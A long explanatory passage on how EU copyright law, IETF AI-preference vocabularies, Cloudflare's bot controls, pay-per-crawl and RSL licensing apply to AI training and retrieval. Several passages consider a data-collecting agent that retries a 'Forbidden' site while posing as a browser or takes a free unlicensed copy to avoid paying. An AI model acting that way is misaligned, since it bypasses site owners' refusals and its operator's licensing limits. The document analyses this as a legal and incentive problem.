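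Shoptet supplies the software for a shop, whereas a picture agency distributes pictures on the photographer's behalf. One argument for treating Shoptet's default as a valid opt-out is that a merchant who accepts the service and leaves the setting alone has adopted it. Another is that if defaults did not count, collectors would have an excuse to disregard identical lines that owners had chosen. The argument against is that the directive makes mining lawful unless somebody expressly objects. If a platform could object for tens of thousands of customers at once, mining would in practice require permission on all their sites, a change that no legislator decided on.

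Even if the default counts as the merchant's decision, it may not cover everything on the page. The same line could validly reserve rights in a description the merchant wrote but not in the manufacturer's photograph beside it, because an ordinary licence to display a picture may not include the authority to reserve rights in it.

### Like Company v Google: the questions about training

Like Company, which operates several Hungarian news portals, claims that Google trained Gemini's models on the portals' articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. According to Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Google replied that the answers neither reproduced the articles nor made them available to the public, and that exceptions such as Article 4 would cover any copying. A court near Budapest referred four questions to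 the EU's Court of Justice. IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) describes this as the first referral to the Court of Justice on AI and copyright.

Advocate General Szpunar presented his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General independently proposes a solution before the judges deliberate. The judges are free to reject it, but Cornelißen notes that they often follow such opinions. They have not set a date for the judgment.

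*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. Szpunar argues that nothing indicates Google trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious because the facts were unclear and the consequences could be far-reaching. Szpunar's advice addresses that concern, but he still discusses training at length, warning that some of his views on it are provisional.

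He argues that copyright is relevant because training involves copying, both when developers prepare the data and during training itself. He also argues that the mining exception covers this copying, given the exception's wording, context and purpose, and that it passes the "three-step test". This test requires an exception to copyright to concern a special case, leave the normal exploitation of works intact and not harm rightholders unreasonably.

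The last part is the easiest to challenge. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, went through all 239 points of the opinion and found that Szpunar acknowledges a market for training licences and accepts that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar weighs this against the high cost of negotiating individual licences and the principle that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. The Hamburg judges also did not accept Kneschke's objection that training sets help make possible free substitutes for photographers' work.

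Szpunar's permission does not extend to collecting from manifestly illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or circumventing technical protection, and developers must respect valid reservations. For checking compliance, he refers owners to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. That summary covers the main sources, so the photographer could rarely use it to find out whether an agent had taken pictures from her small site.

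The German industry association Bitkom (2026) sees broad agreement that Article 4 covers AI training and expected this case to clarify the point. If the judges follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will probably not rule on training. His analysis would then be influential advice, and national courts would continue to decide the question case by case.

### Live retrieval of press articles

Szpunar treats the chatbot's answers separately. Gemini can fetch current web pages and base an answer on them, which he regards as an online use of the articles. *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Spanish version of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, lists two factors that determine whether this use infringes. The first is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall or an effective barrier to scraping. The second is whether the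 answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use, because the right protects a publisher's investment and does not give it a monopoly on the news.

If such wording appears systematically in answers about an article, the chatbot also makes the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if these uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar thinks Google seems to have taken appropriate measures, so Like Company could still lose.

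Google argued that a publisher who leaves its articles open has implicitly agreed to their use. Szpunar rejects this because the same Google bots collect pages for the search engine and the chatbot, and blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines" (quoted by Schrepel). He took a similar position in a Belgian case on 19 November. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he described reusing an article that a publisher has already put online as a separate act, which the publisher must be able to refuse.

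Silence therefore has different consequences for the two uses:

| | Training | Live retrieval of a press article |
|---|---|---|
| Szpunar's starting point | The mining exception generally permits it | The press publishers' right applies |
| If the owner says nothing | Developers may train | Silence is not consent |
| How the owner can refuse | A machine-readable reservation | Effective technical barriers |
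| What else matters | Lawful access | Lawful access and the wording of the answer |

Schrepel, who studies competition law, doubts that publishers can refuse in practice. Szpunar believes that his solution puts them in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles. But a publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the readers who come from Google's search engine, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's article. Schrepel adds that the opinion cites none of the competition authorities that have examined this market. His criticism applies best to companies that run both a search engine and a chatbot. A publisher can use a barrier against an independent agent without losing search visitors, if it can recognise the agent.

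### Who is responsible when the model picks the source

None of these rules places duties on a model. Article 4 is a defence for whoever makes the copy, so if an agent saves an article despite a valid reservation, a court would presumably hold the person or company running the agent responsible. The operator could not excuse the copying by saying the agent made the choice, because a valid reservation rules out the exception even if nobody noticed it.

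The AI Act duty covers fewer people because it applies only to providers of general-purpose models. Under Commission guidelines of 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An agent that trains a small model for ten hours on one processor, as in PostTrainBench, uses far less than that. Its operator must still respect reservations under Article 4 but would not need the policy that the AI Act requires.

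Responsibility might also extend to the company whose tool fetched the page. Szpunar's test for chatbot providers would be a useful starting point, though he did not write it for training data. Copying is inherent in a service that exists to build training sets, so its operator would be responsible under the first part of the test. The responsibility of a company that offers a general web tool would more likely depend on the second part, and it would be hard to argue that the company had credible safeguards if its tool never looked for reservations, or if it passed pages on without them.

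The requirement of lawful access creates a further risk for an agent that receives a "Forbidden" response and gets the page by retrying under a browser's name. Szpunar's condition concerns the circumvention of effective measures, and a court might not consider a filter effective if a change of name defeats it. But the agent would have recognised a refusal and got around it, which would weaken a claim of lawful access. A plain robots.txt file blocks nothing, so ignoring it circumvents no measure, though it does disregard a reservation of rights if the file contains a valid one.

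An agent can also lack lawful access without circumventing anything. The MIT label on Books3, for example, did not make its pirated books a legal source. Szpunar's examples concern manifestly illegal sources, and it is uncertain how carefully an operator would have to investigate a collection that looked legitimate.

### When one fetch serves two purposes

Suppose a newspaper's site has no paywall but carries the line "ai-train=no" for all visitors. An agent reads an article about a drug recall and tells its user, in its own words, which batches the manufacturer has recalled. Reading and summarising the article in this way is probably lawful under Szpunar's approach. If the agent then copies the article into a training set, that copy serves a different purpose, which the newspaper has reserved, so the lawful visit does not justify it.

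Without the line, the result is almost the reverse. Article 4 would let the agent add the whole article to the training set, but the agent could not repeat the article closely in its answer. An operator who wants to rely on either permission therefore needs to know what each copy is for, and cannot decide when the page arrives whether every later use will be lawful.

The directive does not specify what happens if the owner adds a reservation between the two uses. On one reading, a copy made for mining before the reservation remains lawful for as long as that mining requires it. This would not help the agent in the example, which made its first copy to produce an answer. When it makes a training copy at five past ten, the reservation in force at that time should count. The operator therefore has a legal reason to check again for a reservation before saving, preferably on the live site.

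Signals that distinguish the two uses would make this easier. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal that opts out of training but not retrieval. The Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining. If the Court of Justice agreed, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, Article 4 would apply to almost all automated reading. A reservation against mining could then prohibit the copy an agent makes to find out what a page contains, as well as the copy it trains on. Site owners who want search engines to visit would have to word their reservations carefully.

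### Collection outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so EU law does not automatically apply to a copy that an agent makes in Virginia. Szpunar discusses, as a hypothetical question, whether EU law can protect works against training abroad. He is firmer on retrieval and considers that EU law may regulate the use of press articles in this case, where a Hungarian publisher complains about answers from a service available in Hungary.

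Under the AI Act's preamble, any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect reservations of rights wherever the copying took place, so moving its servers does not avoid the duty. But the company owes this duty to regulators, and it does not make copying in the United States an infringement of European copyright.

National courts may also prohibit copying that takes place in other countries. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, prohibited a defendant from copying certain musical works in the United States to train a music generator. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. This first-instance judgment concerns named songs and does not establish that reservations under Article 4 apply abroad.

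An agent could collect data in one country and publish it in a second, and others could train on it in a third. If a company in Germany downloads a data set that an agent built in the United States, the download is a new copy, and German law applies to it. The company would need to respect the valid reservations of everyone whose work is in the data set, although the agent may not have recorded any. Unless the data set lists the works' original web addresses, the company has no practical way to check for reservations.

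## The internet standards group's vocabulary for AI preferences

Courts could decide more easily which reservations count if website owners and developers used the same terms. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the formal robots.txt standard, set up a working group called AI Preferences to agree on such terms. The group is writing two documents. One is a short vocabulary of uses that an owner can allow or refuse. The other specifies how to attach those choices to content, in robots.txt or an HTTP header.

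*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, eds., 2026) makes clear that stating a preference with the vocabulary does not ensure that anyone follows it. A finished standard would give a system that selects its own training data a clear statement to read, but the law, a contract or the system's operator would have to make the system obey it.

### Training, AI use and search

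The newest version of the vocabulary, number 08, dates from September 2026. In it, Keller and Thomson define three uses of an "asset", which can be any digital file or stream of data.

| Label | Use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Training a model that performs only non-generative tasks |
| ai-use | Giving the asset to a generative model as input | Assets that the user provides directly, and anything that counts as training |
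| search | Selecting assets and directing users to their location | Summaries made from the assets |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, so the first category covers a ten-hour post-training run as well as the pretraining of a large model.

In the December 2025 version, Keller and Thomson applied a preference about a general use to any narrower use within it, unless the owner had stated a different preference about the narrower one. Version 08 has no such rule, but search overrides the other two categories. If an owner allows search and refuses training, a search engine may still train a model on her pages, as long as the model and its outputs are used only to produce search results with links.

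Suppose the photographer from the earlier examples puts this in her robots.txt file, following a sample from the attachment draft that *Initiative profile* reproduces:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The photographer allows any crawler to fetch any page on the site and allows search engines to use the content, but does not want anyone to train a generative model on it. The photographer has expressed no preference about AI answers.

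For each use, the result is "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown". Here ai-use is unknown, and all three uses would be unknown if the site had no Content-Usage line. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a recipient should do with an unknown preference. In the EU, silence usually counts as permission under copyright law but not as consent under data protection law.

A recipient may also find several statements about the same asset, for example one in robots.txt and another in a header. A single refusal is enough to disallow a use. Without a refusal, the use is allowed if at least one statement permits it. An agreement between the owner and a developer can override the result, so a company with a licence to train on the photographer's pictures can ignore the "n".

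Programs have to read the line strictly. The only valid answers are "y" and "n", so "train-ai=no" leaves the preference unknown. A program must ignore a label it doesn't recognise, such as "ai-train", and a capital letter in any label makes the entire line unreadable. These rules suit a simple crawler, but a language model would easily recognise "train-ai=no" as a refusal. A data-selecting system that treated the preference as unknown would be relying on a typing error. Its operator should count misformatted refusals like this as valid, especially since European courts may accept reservations in ordinary language.

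Under version 08, a recipient of AI preferences "has a choice whether to follow those preferences". Under one passage, compliance would include passing on the preferences attached to the training data whenever somebody distributes the trained model, or at least stating which uses are consistent with them. The group has not decided whether to keep this passage.

### How the group missed two deadlines

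The group originally planned to finish in August 2025. Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's editors, explains in Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) that this date followed the timetable of the EU's AI Act. The European and IETF processes were independent, but people expected each to inform the other. Instead, the AI Act's duty to respect reservations took effect before the vocabulary existed.

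The main obstacle was already apparent at a meeting in Madrid in July 2025. Most of the discussion there concerned a category for AI use outside training, according to an Open Future update from that August. Opponents called it too broad and wanted a vocabulary limited to training. In September the group nevertheless held a last call, the final round of objections before a working group sends a document on for approval. Needham (2025) replied for the BBC in *WG Last Call* on the closing day, 18 September. The draft failed, and five days later the group's deadline moved to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* history page.

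In October, participants met in Zürich and tried defining the categories by a system's outputs instead of its inputs, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). But an IETF summary of a November meeting describes the group as "back to square one", with every proposed term in dispute.

The group then aimed for a narrower agreement, a "Minimal Viable Product" according to an IETF summary from March 2026. IETF minutes from the same month record that the editors had removed many of the contentious terms. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, said the group made progress at its special meetings but little in between.

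The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show why even two or three categories were hard to define. Participants disagreed about whether a refusal of AI training should also cover spam filters and software that detects images of child abuse. A narrow definition would exclude these tools. But if the definition depended on what a model was designed for, a developer could train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate text. Overall, participants preferred a broad definition covering AI models in general. By Keller and Thomson's August version, however, the category covered only models that generate content.

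Search was difficult to define because search engines also use AI. Participants had to decide whether a search engine may train a model to rank pages, and whether a translated excerpt still counts as an excerpt. Three quarters of those polled wanted to drop the requirement that excerpts be verbatim, so that translation and text-to-speech could count as search.

The dispute about AI use concerns money as well as wording. Some participants argued that retrieval for AI answers is replacing search visits, which hurts small publishers, and that the answers can damage a brand by mixing up its content, as in a "Frankenstein recipe" assembled from several sources. Another participant replied that controlling how people use published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise defends automated access as essential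 to tools for finding, preserving and analysing information online in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026).

This objection is stronger against ai-use than against train-ai. A refusal of AI use would apply to a historian's research assistant as much as to a commercial answer service, since both give a page to a generative model. The December 2025 draft tried to protect such work by listing reasons for ignoring a preference, including research, preservation and accessibility. In April, some participants wanted to keep a list to reassure cautious libraries and universities, while others thought granting exceptions went beyond the group's remit. The August version no longer contained such a list.

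That version had only two categories, training and search. The group met in person at the end of August, and the September version brought AI use back. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that participants have made progress on training and have mostly agreed on search, at least provisionally, but still disagree about AI use. The August 2026 deadline passed without a finished vocabulary. Version 08, still the newest at the end of November, carries a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

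### Four companies choose a simpler signal

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a narrower signal that borrows the group's definition of AI training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it, and Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun to build support, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports. The proposal's own example looks like this:

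```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where a crawler's name would normally go. The group disallows AI training on the whole site except for the press kit. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* adds no new commands to robots.txt, which is its practical advantage over a Content-Usage line. Google's software, for example, discards lines it doesn't recognise, whereas any program that can look up the rules for GPTBot can look up the rules for this invented name in the same way.

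The signal applies only to training, so it does not stop a crawler from fetching a page. Refusals already in the file do not carry over to it. Sasson (2026) writes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a group marked with an asterisk cannot match the new name, so even a site that closes itself to all crawlers has expressed no preference under Kelley's scheme. The photographer's rules for GPTBot and CCBot do not express one either.

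Kelley's document is an individual submission without formal standing at the IETF. Cooper points out that anyone can file one and that more than a thousand arrive each year. But if website owners change their files to suit the four companies, she thinks the signal could become the standard in practice, whatever the working group decides.

The companies plan to interpret it differently. Google will treat a site that uses it as having disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that name. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding (giving a model current pages to base its answers on), so a site that refuses training could also be removed from some of Gemini's answers. Microsoft will apply the signal only to training and offer a separate setting for grounding. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have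 given no date.

Like Shoptet's line, the signal specifies a use, so it can apply to an agent that identifies itself as a browser. But the agent still has to look for the signal, and the companies' promises may not cover their customers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training". The working group's definition includes any change to a generative model's parameters, so it covers a customer whose agent fine-tunes a small model, but OpenAI's promise may not.

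### Content Signals and the TDM Reservation Protocol

While the IETF group was revising its categories, others published their own, which Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes as "a proliferation of vocabularies". In September 2025, Cloudflare launched Content Signals, the format Shoptet's opt-out line uses. In October, Tremante and Romm (2025) submitted a version of it to the IETF as *AIPREF Content Signals*.

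| Signal | Smallest unit | Uses it distinguishes | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF vocabulary, version 08 | A single file, through a header | Training, AI use, search | Still a draft |
| Kelley's training signal | A path on a site | Training only | Four companies preparing support |
| Content Signals | A site, through a line in robots.txt | Training, AI input, search | Default on Shoptet; part of Cloudflare's managed robots.txt |
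| TDM Reservation Protocol | A page or file, through a page tag or header | None; a single answer for all text and data mining | 4% of the GPTBot-blocking sites in IPTC's survey |

The TDM Reservation Protocol fits European law most closely because it reserves exactly the activity that Article 4 permits. It is also the least fine-grained option. An owner can use Content Signals to allow search results but refuse training, whereas a reservation against all mining might also cover the copies that a search engine makes.

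The unit matters most for photographs. An agent can read a header that arrives with a photograph, even if it never visits the photographer's page. To find a Content Signal, it has to open the robots.txt file of the server that holds the photograph, and that server may belong to a content delivery network.

In principle, a program can translate between these signals. At the April meeting, Keller noted that the "AI input" category in Content Signals was meant to be compatible with the IETF's work. Other formats may use the vocabulary's categories if they define a clear mapping, but the vocabulary itself includes none for Content Signals or the TDM protocol. A developer who supports all of them must therefore decide whether a reservation against mining also applies to search.

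### The case for waiting

Regulators that want to tell developers which signals to obey could wait for the IETF or recognise existing signals now. The European Commission faces this choice with its list of accepted protocols, which it had still not published in October.

There are good reasons to wait. A company that built its software on the August version would have had no category for AI answers a month later. If each jurisdiction endorses a different signal, owners will have to maintain several files and developers to read them all. An early choice could also favour the companies that control the most traffic. Kelley's signal, for instance, lacks a search category, and two of its supporters, Google and Microsoft, run almost the entire web search market. Cooper thinks they missed a chance to make "search yes, training no" simple to express.

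But waiting affects the two sides differently. While the terms remain unsettled, Article 4 treats an owner's silence as permission, and developers cannot easily remove a work from a model trained on it. The group has also missed its deadline twice, so the wait for a standard might last years.

Waiting seems hard to justify for refusals of training. The definition is close to settled, four large companies already plan to use it, and respecting a few redundant signals is a small burden for a developer. Waiting makes more sense for AI use, because the group still hasn't agreed on what an owner would be refusing.

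### An agent reads first and trains later

An agent might open one of the photographer's pages to research an answer about herons and later try to train on the photograph. Her line disallows training and leaves AI use unknown. Her refusal still applies to the training, because the vocabulary treats each use separately, whatever the agent's reason for opening the page. In April the working group confirmed this separation between obtaining content and using it.

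The vocabulary does not determine when the training use begins. Keller and Thomson define the training use as changing a model's parameters, which happens only at the end of the process. An agent that saves the picture in a pool has not done that yet, and neither has a system like Dataset Factory that publishes a data set for others. On a literal reading, the operator of such a system could claim to respect "train-ai=n" while distributing the photographer's pictures to people who will train on them. For a system that chooses data, the refusal would need to take effect at selection, but the draft does not require this. The draft also does not specify which preference applies if the photographer changes her line between the fetch and the training.

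Whether the refusal covers the training may also depend on the agent's purpose. If the agent collects bird pictures for an app that only names the species, the model is not generative, and "train-ai=n" doesn't apply. But if the agent publishes the pictures, somebody else could use them to train an image generator, and the agent cannot know in advance whether anyone will.

It can be unclear whether an AI system may even read a page to judge its value. Suppose the photographer added "ai-use=n". The draft excludes models used for classification, ranking or scoring from its definition of a generative model, even if they also write out their reasons. Craw4LLM's classifier could therefore score her page, and presumably so could a language model that only scored pages. But the agents in PostTrainBench used one model to assess data, write programs and plan the next step. Whether such an agent could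 read her page might depend on whether one considers the scoring alone or the whole run.

The exception for assets that the user provides directly creates a similar difficulty. It clearly doesn't cover pages that an agent finds on its own. The group is still considering whether the exception covers a page whose address the user pastes in. If it does, an operator could give the agent a list of ten thousand addresses and argue that "ai-use=n" applied to none of them. Refusals of training would still apply.

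### Copies without their labels, and labels that disagree

A preference belongs to an asset, so in principle it still applies after somebody copies the file to another site, but the robots.txt line and the header aren't copied with it. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that recipients won't know about a preference if it arrives by a method they don't recognise. If the photographer's heron photo appears on a sharing site without any statement of preference, an agent that checks only that site will get "unknown" for all three uses.

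The uploader might even have written "train-ai=y". The draft has no general way to authenticate who made a statement, and a line in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. If the agent also found the photographer's original page, her refusal would override the uploader's permission, but the agent would first have to know that the original existed.

Data set publishers could solve much of this by recording the three preferences beside each picture. The vocabulary allows this, because its categories work without robots.txt or headers, but does not require it. The disputed passage on trained models includes a request that companies pass on owners' preferences with a model, but no similar request that publishers pass them on with a data set.

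Contradictory signals are easier to resolve. If robots.txt disallows training and the header on a photograph allows it, the draft's default rule is to refuse, so the agent does not need to guess which statement is newer or who wrote it. If both answers appear in the same line, however, the last one counts, so "train-ai=n, train-ai=y" permits training.

The default rule applies only "absent some other means of resolving conflicts", and Microsoft has chosen another means: it will let a page's tag or header override robots.txt for that page. Suppose the photographer's robots.txt refuses training across her site, but a header allows it for one picture. Microsoft may train on that picture under its rule, while a developer who follows the draft's default may not. Microsoft's approach is closer to her wishes if she wrote both statements, but the draft's default protects her better if her hosting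 company added the header without telling her.

A recipient that combines preferences from different vocabularies has even less guidance. For example, a site might allow training in a Content-Usage line but reserve all mining under the TDM protocol. The stricter statement would apply if both concern the same use, but the draft does not establish that they do. The operator should therefore set a rule for such cases in the download program before running it.

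## Blocking, payment and machine-readable licences at the website's door

The IETF's vocabulary lets an owner state a preference, but a collector that ignores it still gets the page. A website can instead withhold the page or send it only after payment. Cloudflare, a network company, offers both options. Requests to its customers' sites pass through its computers first, so it can turn a collector away before the site's own server responds. More than 20% of the web sits behind this network, according to Cloudflare's report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear.

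### Blocking by purpose

In July 2026, a year after it began asking new customers whether to block AI crawlers, Cloudflare gave all customers separate controls for three groups of bots. *Your site, your rules* (Cloudflare, 2026) defines the groups by behaviour: Search bots build an index for answering later questions, Agent bots act for a person in real time, and Training bots collect material to train or fine-tune a model.

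Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a single crawler for both search and training. In July, Cloudflare planned to block these crawlers on every site that had chosen to block training, which would also have cut the sites off from search. It then changed course, as Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports. Since 15 September, owners have had four settings for training:

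| Setting | Crawlers that only collect training data | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Get the page | Get the page |
| Disallow AI Training | Get nothing | Get the page, and a refusal of training in robots.txt |
| Block on pages with ads | Get nothing from those pages | Get nothing from those pages |
| Block | Get nothing | Get nothing, even for search |

Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search. The "Disallow AI Training" option blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The three search companies still receive the page, with a request not to train on it, and Microsoft does not plan to support that request until early 2027.

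An agent that operates a browser counts as an Agent bot even if it saves the page for a training set, so a site that blocks only Training bots would let it in. Cloudflare's July plan also included blocking Agent bots by default, but only for new customers and only on pages with advertisements. That default would not apply to the photographer's portfolio from the earlier examples, which has no advertisements.

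If a site's robots.txt doesn't state the owner's preferences, a later collector also can't learn them from a network block. In August, Cloudflare introduced Bot Preference Sync, which copies an owner's settings into robots.txt and regularly updates the list of crawler names, so the photographer would no longer need to know every new crawler. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports Cloudflare's argument that some crawlers treat a mismatch between the file and the block as a reason to ignore the file or try to get past the block.

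### Signed requests

A block by purpose works only if the network can recognise the visitor, and a bill needs somebody to pay it. Since any program can copy a crawler's name, Cloudflare uses Web Bot Auth, a set of proposals for signing automated requests. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The crawler's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
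2. The operator registers that address and the crawler's name with Cloudflare.
3. The crawler signs every request with the private key.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key.

An impostor can copy an agent's name but cannot produce its signature. In Cloudflare's sample request, the signature covers the name of the site, expires after an hour and contains a random value that makes reuse detectable. It doesn't cover the purpose of the visit, so an agent could send the same signature whether it wanted the page for an answer or for a training set.

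The signature may also identify the wrong party. If thousands of customers run agents on one company's platform, all their agents carry the platform's signature. Cloudflare proposes that the platform pass on the name of the customer operating the agent in another header, along with a statement of what that operator will keep: nothing ("immediate"), an excerpt with a link ("reference") or enough to reproduce the content ("full"). None of these levels mentions training, although an agent that stores pages for a training set could not honestly declare "immediate".

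An operator that abuses its signed identity can lose access to every site that relies on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. This is a serious threat to a company that crawls every day, but it matters little to someone who runs an agent for ten hours. It doesn't affect an agent that leaves its requests unsigned and identifies itself as a browser.

### One cent for a page

Signed identity makes it possible to charge. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl scheme uses a response code, 402 ("Payment Required"), that websites had hardly ever used. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* describes the exchange:

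1. A crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare withholds the page and returns code 402 with a price, such as $0.01.
3. The crawler repeats the request, signed, with a header that agrees to this exact price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and a header that confirms the charge.
5. Later, Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the website's owner.

A crawler can save a step by stating a maximum price in its first request. It pays the owner's price if that is lower than its maximum, and gets a 402 (Payment Required) response if it is higher. An owner can also set a charge for a crawler whose operator has no Cloudflare account. That crawler can't pay, so the charge blocks it and shows the operator that signing up is an option.

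The scheme began as a private beta in July 2025, and Cloudflare was still inviting applications a year later. By then the company had begun to move away from charging per crawl. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because a crawler may fetch a page once for thousands of answers or many times for none. In one experiment Conroy describes, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results. Publishers would earn nothing this way from a model trained on their pages, because the model can use what it learned without the pages appearing in a result.

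Paying the charge also gives the buyer access to a page without settling what they may do with it. Cloudflare's launch post leaves the question of licences for particular uses, such as training, for the future. An agent that had paid would still have to check whether the owner refuses training.

Charging by the page is expensive for a system that reads pages in order to choose among them. Craw4LLM needed to read about 46 million pages to select 20 million. At one cent per page, the crawl would cost about $460,000, or 2.3 cents for each page selected, and $260,000 of that would go on pages it did not select. Such prices would favour crawlers that judge a page from its link or host before opening it.

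Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (2026) describes a planned successor that would not require an account. In July the gateway had only a waiting list. It would use x402, a protocol for paying within an ordinary web request. The buyer pays in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request with proof of payment.

This would suit an agent that finds a new source in the middle of the night, but the owner would learn only that somebody had paid. If the terms forbade training, the owner could not enforce them against anyone unless the site also required a signature, which the gateway will allow.

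### Really Simple Licensing: a price for each use

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard for attaching terms to particular uses. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) has owners publish a licence file and point to it with a "License" line in robots.txt, a header or the page's code. The photographer's file might contain these terms:

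```
<license>
  <permits type="usage">search</permits>
</license>
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
  <payment type="training">
    <amount currency="USD">0.50</amount>
  </payment>
</license>
```

Search engines may use her pictures free of charge, because a licence without a payment element costs nothing. Developers owe 50 cents each time they train on them. Nobody has a licence to use them in AI answers, because she lists only search and training. On a literal reading, an agent that retrained its model ten times in one run would owe $5.

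Other payment types include a subscription, a fee per crawl, a fee each time the content contributes to an AI answer, and attribution with a link. The owner can also limit a licence to certain countries or to non-commercial users, and require reports on how the content was used. A collector that cannot supply those reports has no licence for that use, even if it pays.

Where the file names a licence server, the collector needs a token from it, a string of characters that proves it has a licence:

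1. The operator registers with the server and receives an identifier and a secret.
2. The agent sends both to the server, together with the terms it wants and the address of the content.
3. The server checks the request and issues a token.
4. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the website checks it before sending the page.

The standard doesn't cover registration or billing. *Open Licensing Protocol*, by the payment company Supertab, describes a version in which the server issues a token only after checking that an agreement exists. An agent therefore cannot license a newly discovered site by itself if the agent's operator has no agreement covering that site.

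Shared licences reduce this problem because an operator that accepts one gains access to all the sites that use it. RSL Foundry's *License Servers* lists only one server, which belongs to the RSL Collective, a non-profit run by leading web publishers.

RSL fixes some of the weaknesses of robots.txt. An owner can embed the licence and the work's original address in an image or book file, so an agent that finds a copy on another site can still find her terms. She can also encrypt the file and give the key only to licence holders. A collector has to recheck the terms after 30 days unless the owner sets another period. If two licences conflict, the stricter terms apply.

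Few publishers have adopted RSL. IPTC's *RSL — License*, part of its survey of news sites, finds the RSL licence line in the robots.txt files of two of 502 publishers, Bild and The Guardian. The count excludes other kinds of website, as well as licences placed in headers or pages.

Backers of the RSL standard include Yahoo, Ziff Davis and O'Reilly Media, according to Briefly's *A pay-to-scrape AI licensing standard is now official*. RSL cannot itself block a collector that doesn't pay, but Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which support the standard, can.

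Support from AI companies is much harder to find. None of the employers listed for the specification's nine editors is a leading AI developer. The promise that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic made in October 2026 covers Kelley's training signal, which a website can use to refuse training but not to set a price. A crawler built to skip unfamiliar lines in robots.txt would also skip the line that points to an RSL licence.

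### An agent with $50 to spend

Suppose an operator wants a model to answer questions about birds and gives an agent $50 for training data. The agent finds three sources. A magazine charges two cents for each of 2,000 articles, or $40 in all. A data set on a sharing site offers the same articles for free, with a permissive licence tag that may be wrong. A bird society has 500 excellent field reports, but its server returns "Forbidden".

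By charging, the magazine has made its own site the most expensive source of its articles. An agent that optimises only for the model's score has no reason to pay the $40 when it can take the free copy. It might then retry the society's site, identifying itself as a browser.

| Mechanism | What it makes costly | What stays cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in robots.txt | Nothing directly | Ignoring the refusal |
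| Network block | Fetching from the blocked site | Using a copy from elsewhere |
| Price per page | Fetching honestly from the owner | Using a copy from elsewhere |
| Signed identity | Misconduct by an operator that needs future access | Visiting unsigned |
| RSL licence | Each licensed use, and the registration and reports it requires | Using a copy that has lost its licence |

For the operator, the unlicensed copy saves money as long as

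chance of discovery × cost if discovered < price of the licence

If a licence costs $40 and the chance of discovery is one in a thousand, the licence is the cheaper option only if being caught would cost more than $40,000. The agent pays neither cost, so the operator has to write the licence requirement into the agent's rules, for example by making the download program look for the original source before it accepts a free copy. The agent would then pay any price set for the original or do without it, and would stop if the site returned a "Forbidden" response.

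An agent that can spend money needs spending limits it cannot change. A maximum price per request doesn't stop it from making 10,000 requests, so the download program should also enforce the $50 total. The operator would have to decide which licence terms the agent may accept alone. For example, the agent might accept any licence that allows training, costs up to five cents a page and requires no reports, and refer all others to a person.

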